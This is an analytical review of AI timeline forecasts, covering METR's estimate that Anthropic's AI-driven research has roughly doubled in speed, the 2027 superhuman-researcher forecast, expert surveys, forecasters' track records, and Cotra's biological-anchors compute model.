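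The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the result look firmer than it is because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on the baseline. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, so an ordinary pace afterwards would look fast by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that when METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

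Staff reports are even weaker evidence. Employees who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company's models would not improve 12 times as fast, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the training run.

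Most of the evidence that persuaded METR is not public. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose these removals, and acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It took no payment from Anthropic. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and staff accounts.

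ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious if METR is right about the danger, but the redactions also leave the public unable to judge whether it is. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it an interest in appearing to be ahead, although METR reached its conclusions independently.

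The finding is also narrower than "AI progress has doubled" suggests. METR says that it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because its index focuses on tasks with checkable answers. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe the worry as one about "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at work of this kind. But METR also says that it may have underestimated the acceleration if further automation speeds up research again, and that growth in the index has sometimes lagged behind growth in real-world effects.

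### The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. When the group graded the scenario early in 2026, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the group reversed direction. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is roughly an AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, arrives before 2028.

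They take METR's report, their biggest single source, to mean that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. (If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, the factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) This would put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

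Lifland and colleagues reached their date by several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
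| Tom Davidson's toy model, if better software alone can sustain an explosion in capability | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The agreement among the six methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them start from data about Anthropic, much of it supplied by the company, and the full model is made to match METR's estimate. If Anthropic's true speed-up were 1.3, several of the dates would move together. Adding just the assumption that the AI-driven speed-up was 1.2 in May makes the full model's predicted date later.

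The earlier failure also weakens the new forecast. The earlier model gave the observed result a chance of less than 4 per cent, so it was probably wrong about something, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish what. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Their view changed from "slower than our scenario" to "faster than our scenario" within a year, and it could change again. That is a reason to distrust the exact date, but it does not support the view that such AI is decades away.

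Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar conclusion from the same report, calculating that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Whether the acceleration compounds depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find, a question studied with economic models of self-improvement. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in.

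A superhuman AI researcher would write code, run experiments on computers and read the results, so the forecast does not depend on progress in robotics.

### Anthropic's threshold and its delay

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra's summary, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of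 mid-July was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little independent support to METR's estimate.

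Anthropic has since announced a small slowdown. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company would delay training its next base model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one. Even if Anthropic keeps to the new schedule, a six-week delay at one company is probably too short to count as the substantial slowdown that Lifland and colleagues exclude from their forecast.

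## Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Lifland and colleagues based their forecast for 2027 largely on data about one company, Anthropic. Surveys cover far more people, most of whom have no connection with Anthropic, and the typical respondent expects AGI in the 2040s or later. Sceptics can fairly cite these dates as evidence that AGI is a long way off, though the dates depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

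### Four surveys of published researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites every author it can reach who has published in leading venues. The first two surveys covered two conferences, and those since 2023 have covered six conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the group pays respondents and sends many reminders to raise the response rate.

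AI Impacts did not publish its report on the 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The answers were therefore 21 months old when they were published, and the respondents had not seen GPT-5 or any later model when they answered.

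The table gives the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50 per cent chance of each milestone. Both questions assume that science continues without major disruption.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Much later than HLMI | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

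The HLMI date for the 2022 survey comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the later paper on the 2023 survey by AI Impacts lead Katja Grace and her colleagues, gives the 2022 survey's date as 2060.

The forecast date for HLMI moved by two years between 2016 and 2022, then by 12 in one year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second and third surveys, which probably explains much of the shift. If so, many researchers changed their forecasts only after seeing a finished product, even though the methods behind it had been public for years.

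The newest date is not unusually early compared with older surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an earlier poll in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by around 2040 to 2050, but the poll's definition of HLMI was easier to meet because it covered most professions, not all.

### How many answers become one date

AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which a milestone has a given probability of happening, such as 50 per cent, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. It found in its early surveys that answers depend on the wording, although the two versions should produce the same forecast from the same person. It has used both ever since.

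Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a smooth curve to these three points, which gives that person's probability for every other year. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts used gamma distributions, a family of curves that can have a long tail of late dates. It then averaged the curves:

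F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

where Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the milestone arrives by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The headline date is the year in which F reaches 50 per cent.

An average of this kind can be very unstable. Suppose that half the respondents are certain a milestone will arrive by 2040, and the other half are certain it will arrive after 2150. The average probability then stays at exactly 50 per cent from 2040 to 2150, and one additional respondent would determine whether the headline date is 2040 or after 2150.

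The probability curve for full automation is fairly flat. In the 2023 survey, it rose from 10 per cent in 2037 to 50 per cent in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. The HLMI curve rose about four times as fast, from 10 per cent in 2027 to 50 per cent in 2047. At those rates, a shift of five percentage points in opinion would move the HLMI date by two or three years and the full-automation date by about ten. The 18-year fall in the full-automation date between 2023 and 2024 may therefore reflect quite a small change in researchers' beliefs.

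### Does physical work explain the 56-year gap?

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than HLMI, but respondents in 2024 put it 56 years later. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, but thinks differences in definition and wording may contribute.

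The wording of both questions already includes physical work, so physical work doesn't explain the different answers. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That doesn't fit the wording either, since AI Impacts defines full automation by whether machines *could* be built to do the work.

Respondents may not have read the questions so literally. An AI researcher may think of writing code or answering exam questions when reading "task", but of a surgeon or an electrician when reading "occupation". In that case, physical work would explain part of the gap after all. The survey cannot show whether this happened, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, as the forum post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from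 a difference between the two groups.

The gap also varies too much to reflect a settled view about robots. It fell from 105 years to 56 in two years, and in the 2023 survey it was ten years at the 10 per cent level but 69 at the 50 per cent level. A sceptic can still reasonably ask why headlines quote 2042 and not 2098. AI Impacts itself said in 2022 that leaving the full-automation answers out of its main forecast biased the result. Neither date is clearly a better measure of what researchers think.

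### Who answers and who doesn't

The low response rates would matter most if people who expect powerful AI soon were more likely to reply. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may lean towards an alarmist view. Both criticisms are mainly about the extinction questions, but the same bias could make the forecast dates for powerful AI too early.

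AI Impacts has some good replies. In 2023, about 95 per cent of people who answered one question reached the end, so few left when they saw what the survey was about. Only about 10 per cent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts also looked up demographic details for many people who had not replied. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84 per cent as likely to take part as the average invitee, and those who did take part expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for this would make the overall forecast earlier. But such checks can't detect a difference of opinion between respondents and non-respondents with the same background, and the response rate has since fallen from 15 per cent to 10.

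Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented for another reason. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts says these companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its sample. Their staff use new models before anyone else does and would probably give earlier dates. However, people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join such companies, and many employees own shares. Including more of them would probably make the forecast date earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

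AI Impacts describes the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. It defends the surveys by arguing that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than an unstated guess.

### A forecast that leaves out physical work

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry every month. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

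Its definition of AGI excludes physical work. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

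News reports could easily quote 2050 without its condition. Multiplying the conditional chances by the 80 per cent gives an overall chance of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, reaching 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it favours the sceptic more than the headline date does.

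The comparison with AI Impacts fits the embodiment argument less well. LEAP's date is later than the HLMI date, although HLMI includes physical tasks and LEAP's definition does not. If the need for a body were the main reason people expect AGI to be distant, leaving out physical work should make the date earlier.

Forecasts on Metaculus support the same conclusion. Among other tests, the site's stronger AGI question requires a system to control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car. Sarma and colleagues report that central estimates from prediction markets now fall in the 2030s.

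| Forecast | Does the target include physical work? | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, stronger AGI question | Yes, assembling a model car | 2030s |
| AI Impacts 2024, HLMI | Yes, every task | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters, AGI | No | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, AGI | No | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts 2024, full automation | Yes, every occupation | 2098 |

The groups differ in other ways that may matter more than physical work. Metaculus attracts people who are already interested in AI, whereas LEAP includes economists and policy researchers who may expect slower change. LEAP's definition is also strict because it requires *every* non-physical occupation, so a single one that is difficult for AI would delay AGI. LEAP also asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists. That agreement could come years after the ability, as with the observers Tan and Jaiswal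 describe.

The institute's first LEAP report misstated the results of an earlier question, saying that experts saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out that panellists had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. A panellist could answer 23 per cent while being certain that most of the panel would not choose it. The institute corrected its wording, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The 2026 question avoids the problem because panellists give a probability.

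LEAP's experts also seem to separate AGI from large effects on society. On average, they gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI will be at least as important as agriculture, including an 11 per cent chance that it will rank with the rise of humans. The 35 per cent figure is higher than the roughly 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 that their other answers imply, though the difference may not be exact because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians. Some panellists apparently think AI could transform the world before it can do every desk job, which counts against the assumption that only general intelligence can have enormous consequences.

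### Doubts about current methods

The 2025 survey that Brookings cites came from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). About three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is some of the best survey evidence for LeCun's view that language models are not enough for AGI, although the question was about methods, not when AGI would arrive.

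Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small poll from October 2026, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. About 52 per cent said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19 per cent were confident that current methods would suffice. Yet 66 per cent said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. The 52 and 66 per cent groups must overlap, so at least 18 per cent of respondents think AGI needs a breakthrough but do not think it is far away.

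The poll is too small to represent the field, and its definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. About 22 per cent said that such a system already exists, which suggests that respondents applied quite different standards. But the poll does show that a person can doubt scaling and still expect AGI soon. Companies also keep changing their methods, so a respondent who rejected "current approaches" in 2025 might count some later improvement as the missing breakthrough.

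### Recent predictions and what happened

Many forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can already be checked, unlike those for 2050. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's predictions with 18 months of results. He is a LEAP panellist and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he has a stake in the result. In his numerical forecasts, he too mostly underestimated progress.

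| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
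| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The time-horizon forecast went out of date almost immediately. When the LEAP round opened on 20 April, the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR published a figure of about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a model would reach an eight-hour horizon. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from about three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, or about ten months even at METR's original rate of seven months per doubling, so the experts' answer implies a sharp slowdown.

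Respondents to an earlier survey made the same kind of mistake. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a FrontierMath score of 24 per cent. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score already exceeded the median prediction for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

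In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 by about twice as much as experts did, and their forecast date for AGI is now slightly earlier than the experts'.

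Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. His median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

### Do these errors apply to AGI dates?

These results don't necessarily mean that the AGI dates are also too late. One reason is that the errors in the table probably share a cause, since Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. If most forecasters expected a partial return to the old trend, the five errors are closer to one mistake than to five separate ones.

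Benchmark scores can also rise while models still fail at certain kinds of problems. But a definition of AGI that covers every occupation is not met until AI can do all of them, and the last may involve the messy work that tests leave out. The correct forecasts about GDP and jobs suggest that high scores take time to turn into changes in ordinary work.

Even if forecasters are biased, it is hard to say how to correct their forecasts. In August 2025 Todd expected models to score 97 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030. They reached 94 per cent in about 13 months, more than three years early. If forecasts are usually three or four years too late, the LEAP experts' date of 2050 for AGI moves to 2046 or 2047. But Todd also overestimated the waiting time by a factor of four or five, and dividing the 24 years between 2026 and 2050 by that factor would put AGI in the early 2030s.

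Mathematics is one of the few areas where a long-range forecast can be checked. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In the 2024 survey, the median date was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that LEAP's experts were more optimistic, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd notes that full validation could take several years.

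If the proof holds, the researchers surveyed in 2024 were wrong by about 28 years on a question they expected to stay open for 30. This is much stronger evidence against their long-range dates than a missed benchmark forecast, because they predicted a longer wait for this result than for HLMI. But it is only one question among many, in a subject where a computer can often check the answer. No comparable result exists for jobs that require physical skill or judgement about people, so the error in mathematics casts more doubt on the survey's dates for intellectual work than on its dates for full automation.

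## Comparisons of computing power with the human brain

Besides surveying researchers, forecasters can estimate when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with the human brain. They estimate how much computation the brain performs, add an allowance for the inefficiency of human engineering, and work out when a company could afford the total. If computers still fell far short of the brain, sceptics would have a reason, separate from the embodiment argument, to think AGI is distant.

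### How fast the brain computes

In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec published a well-known estimate of when affordable computers would match the speed of the human brain. He started with the computing speed needed to imitate the retina's image processing, which engineers could already do, and scaled it up to the whole brain.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

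- The mechanistic method estimates the computation required to model the brain's working parts in enough detail to reproduce its performance.
- The functional method takes a part whose job artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up. Moravec's estimate was of this kind.
- The limit method combines the brain's energy budget with the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit of information. This gives an upper bound.
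- The communication method works from how much information the brain can move around. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and did not check the estimates.

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a signal crosses each one roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 crossings a second. If imitating each crossing takes 1 to 100 FLOP, imitating all of them takes 10^13 to about 10^17 FLOP/s, which is roughly the range Carlsmith finds plausible.

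He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He is a philosopher by training and stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He also suspects the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

Computers had already reached these speeds when Carlsmith wrote. A graphics chip costing about $10,000 ran at 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, ran at 4 × 10^17. He did not conclude that AI as capable as the brain was close. His figures assume the right software, which may be very hard to create, and a machine with enough memory that can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy.

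Developers now obtain software by training it, so machine learning turns part of the software problem back into a hardware problem. Training takes far more computation than running the trained model. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, faults Moravec for ignoring the training phase, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

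### Six estimates of the training required

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to include training. She asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning a single model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It might do this by taking over a wide range of jobs or by doing the hardest parts of science and engineering.

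She first estimated how much computation such a model would have needed with the methods of 2020. She used six biological anchors, each of which uses a biological quantity as a guide.

The evolution anchor counts all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries. About 10^16 seconds have passed since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumes that the typical ancestor was as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time. Multiplying these three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP, which is the figure in Cotra's report, though some later accounts give 10^45.

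Four of the other anchors start from the brain's speed. Cotra takes 10^15 FLOP/s as her central figure for the brain and assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because engineers' designs are probably less efficient. The computation for training is then

C = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the model's computation per subjective second (the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second). P is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and K × P^α is the number of examples it must learn from. Cotra's central values are F = 10^16, P = 3 × 10^14, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

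The remaining quantity, H, is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This evidence comes almost immediately, with the next word, when a model is learning to predict text, but it might take months when the model has to become good at learning new professions. With a horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the formula gives 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra's full calculation, which uses a range of values for each quantity, has a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

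The table lists the anchors from the lowest estimate of required computing power to the highest. The weight is Cotra's probability that the true requirement is roughly equal to the anchor's estimate.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times the brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Feedback within 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
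| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and feedback over years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback within 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Feedback within about 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | – | 10% |

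Cotra calls the long-horizon network a naive default that errs on the cautious side. Evolution selected people for learning quickly, but this selection could act only over whole lives, so training a model to learn as quickly might require feedback over similar periods. She gives more weight to shorter horizons because developers may find ways to avoid such long feedback periods. For example, a human rater can reward a step whose benefit will come years later, as a parent praises a child for brushing their teeth. Developers might also train a model on short steps of reasoning and have it combine many of them.

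She doubts the genome anchor because nobody knew how to design a network with so few adjustable numbers relative to its computing speed. She thinks the evolution anchor is probably too high. DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. She estimates that animal nervous systems performed that much computation in less than a second, and the first animals with neurons could do far less than AlphaStar.

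### What a lifetime of computation buys

A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach full productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain performs

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

in that time. According to Epoch AI, Google used about 2.5 times as much to train its PaLM language model, which it released in 2022. The largest training runs have since passed the figure several hundredfold.

A shortage of computation is therefore a poor explanation for what current models cannot do. This holds across the range Carlsmith finds plausible for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which amounts to 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over a lifetime. It fails only if the brain is much faster than he thinks. At 10^21 FLOP/s, a lifetime would take 10^30 FLOP, more than any training run has used.

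Passing the brain's figure doesn't make a model equal to an adult, and Cotra never expected it to. Networks learn far less from each example than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, or roughly 100 lifetimes of experience as Cotra counts them, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also start with evolved abilities, such as a feel for faces, the structure of language and how objects move. For reasons like these, Cotra set the middle of the lifetime anchor about 1,000 times above the brain's figure. She then raised it to 10^28, because several companies could have afforded the lower amounts by 2020 and none had produced a transformative model.

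Whether the lifetime anchor has since been tested depends on how much algorithms have improved, because the anchors assume the methods of 2020. If better algorithms have made each FLOP three times as effective every year, a gain of about 730 times over six years, then a 2026 run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020. That is some 20 times the lifetime anchor's median, but still about 50 times below the short-horizon anchor's. If the annual gain was only 1.3 times, the run is equivalent to 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is below both medians. On the faster estimate, developers have mostly tested the lifetime anchor without producing an industrial revolution, though the economic effects may simply be late.

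### From FLOP to a date near 2050

Cotra forecast three trends to turn computing requirements into dates. In Epoch AI's summary of the report, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen about a millionfold. Every two to three years, better algorithms halve the computation required, up to a limit that differs between anchors. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy.

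A rough calculation shows how these trends lead to a date around the middle of the century. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought at most about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, which becomes 4 × 10^17 by 2025 if the price halves twice. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, she also expected somebody to spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025, which would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor is about 75 million times higher. Together the three trends multiply effective compute by roughly 2.5 a year, which would close the gap in about 20 years, by 2045. The date moves later because spending and algorithmic progress approach their limits.

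Cotra's full model gives a 10 per cent chance that a developer could afford the training by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Even if Cotra's assumptions are accepted, the distribution is too narrow. She used single numbers for prices, spending and algorithms, so it leaves out her uncertainty about them, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out. She called these numbers much more tentative than her estimates for the anchors and encouraged readers to substitute their own.

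Superforecasters in the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecast some of the inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their median answers move the model's date for transformative AI to about 2090. They expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. By then, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. Spending since has been much closer to her forecast than to theirs.

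### The missing factor of three

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, finds that Cotra's model was nearly right about spending and the price of computation but badly wrong about algorithms. She expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30 per cent a year, while Epoch estimates that it grew by about 200 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025.

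Combined with physical computation growing 3.6 times a year, that makes effective compute grow 10.7 times a year. Alexander puts the growth that Cotra had expected at 3.6 times. (The two figures of 3.6 are a coincidence. One includes better algorithms and the other doesn't.) The time needed to close a gap G at an annual growth factor g is

t = ln G / ln g

A gap of 10^5 would take 9.0 years to close at growth of 3.6 times a year, and 4.9 years at 10.7 times a year. Correcting only the figure for algorithms would reduce the 9.0 years to about 5.4, so that figure accounts for most of the difference.

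The difference between the two growth rates matters more over the whole distance. Training GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is about 3 × 10^11 times higher. Training compute would close that gap in 21 years at the slower rate, around 2041, and in 11 years at the faster one, around 2031. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important, because the factor of 10^7 between the short- and long-horizon anchors takes nearly 13 years to cross at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one.

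Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. Astral Codex Ten reports that this moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox replaced Davidson's inputs with Epoch's newer figures, and the same model gave 2030.

This revision shows that a forecast can move 13 years when its inputs change. It doesn't confirm the model, since the new date is also untested. Alexander observes that 2030 matches current opinion, but the people who hold that opinion have watched the same trends. The growth rate may also fall. Cotra expected spending to reach a ceiling eventually, and a company that multiplies its computing budget every year will reach one sooner than she expected. If effective compute grew 10.7 times a year for three years and 3.6 times a year after that, a gap of 10^5 would take about six and a half years to close.

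### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. By 2019, the best program needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The computation required had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by about 68 per cent a year.

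She reduced the rate to about half of what the study had measured, for two reasons. Researchers can tune their methods directly to a well-defined benchmark, but not to a transformative task that no machine has yet performed. Such a task might also depend on separate advances in several areas, such as vision, language and motor control.

For the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, she also capped the total improvement in algorithmic efficiency at about a hundredfold by 2100. If efficiency tripled every year, it would reach that cap in just over four years.

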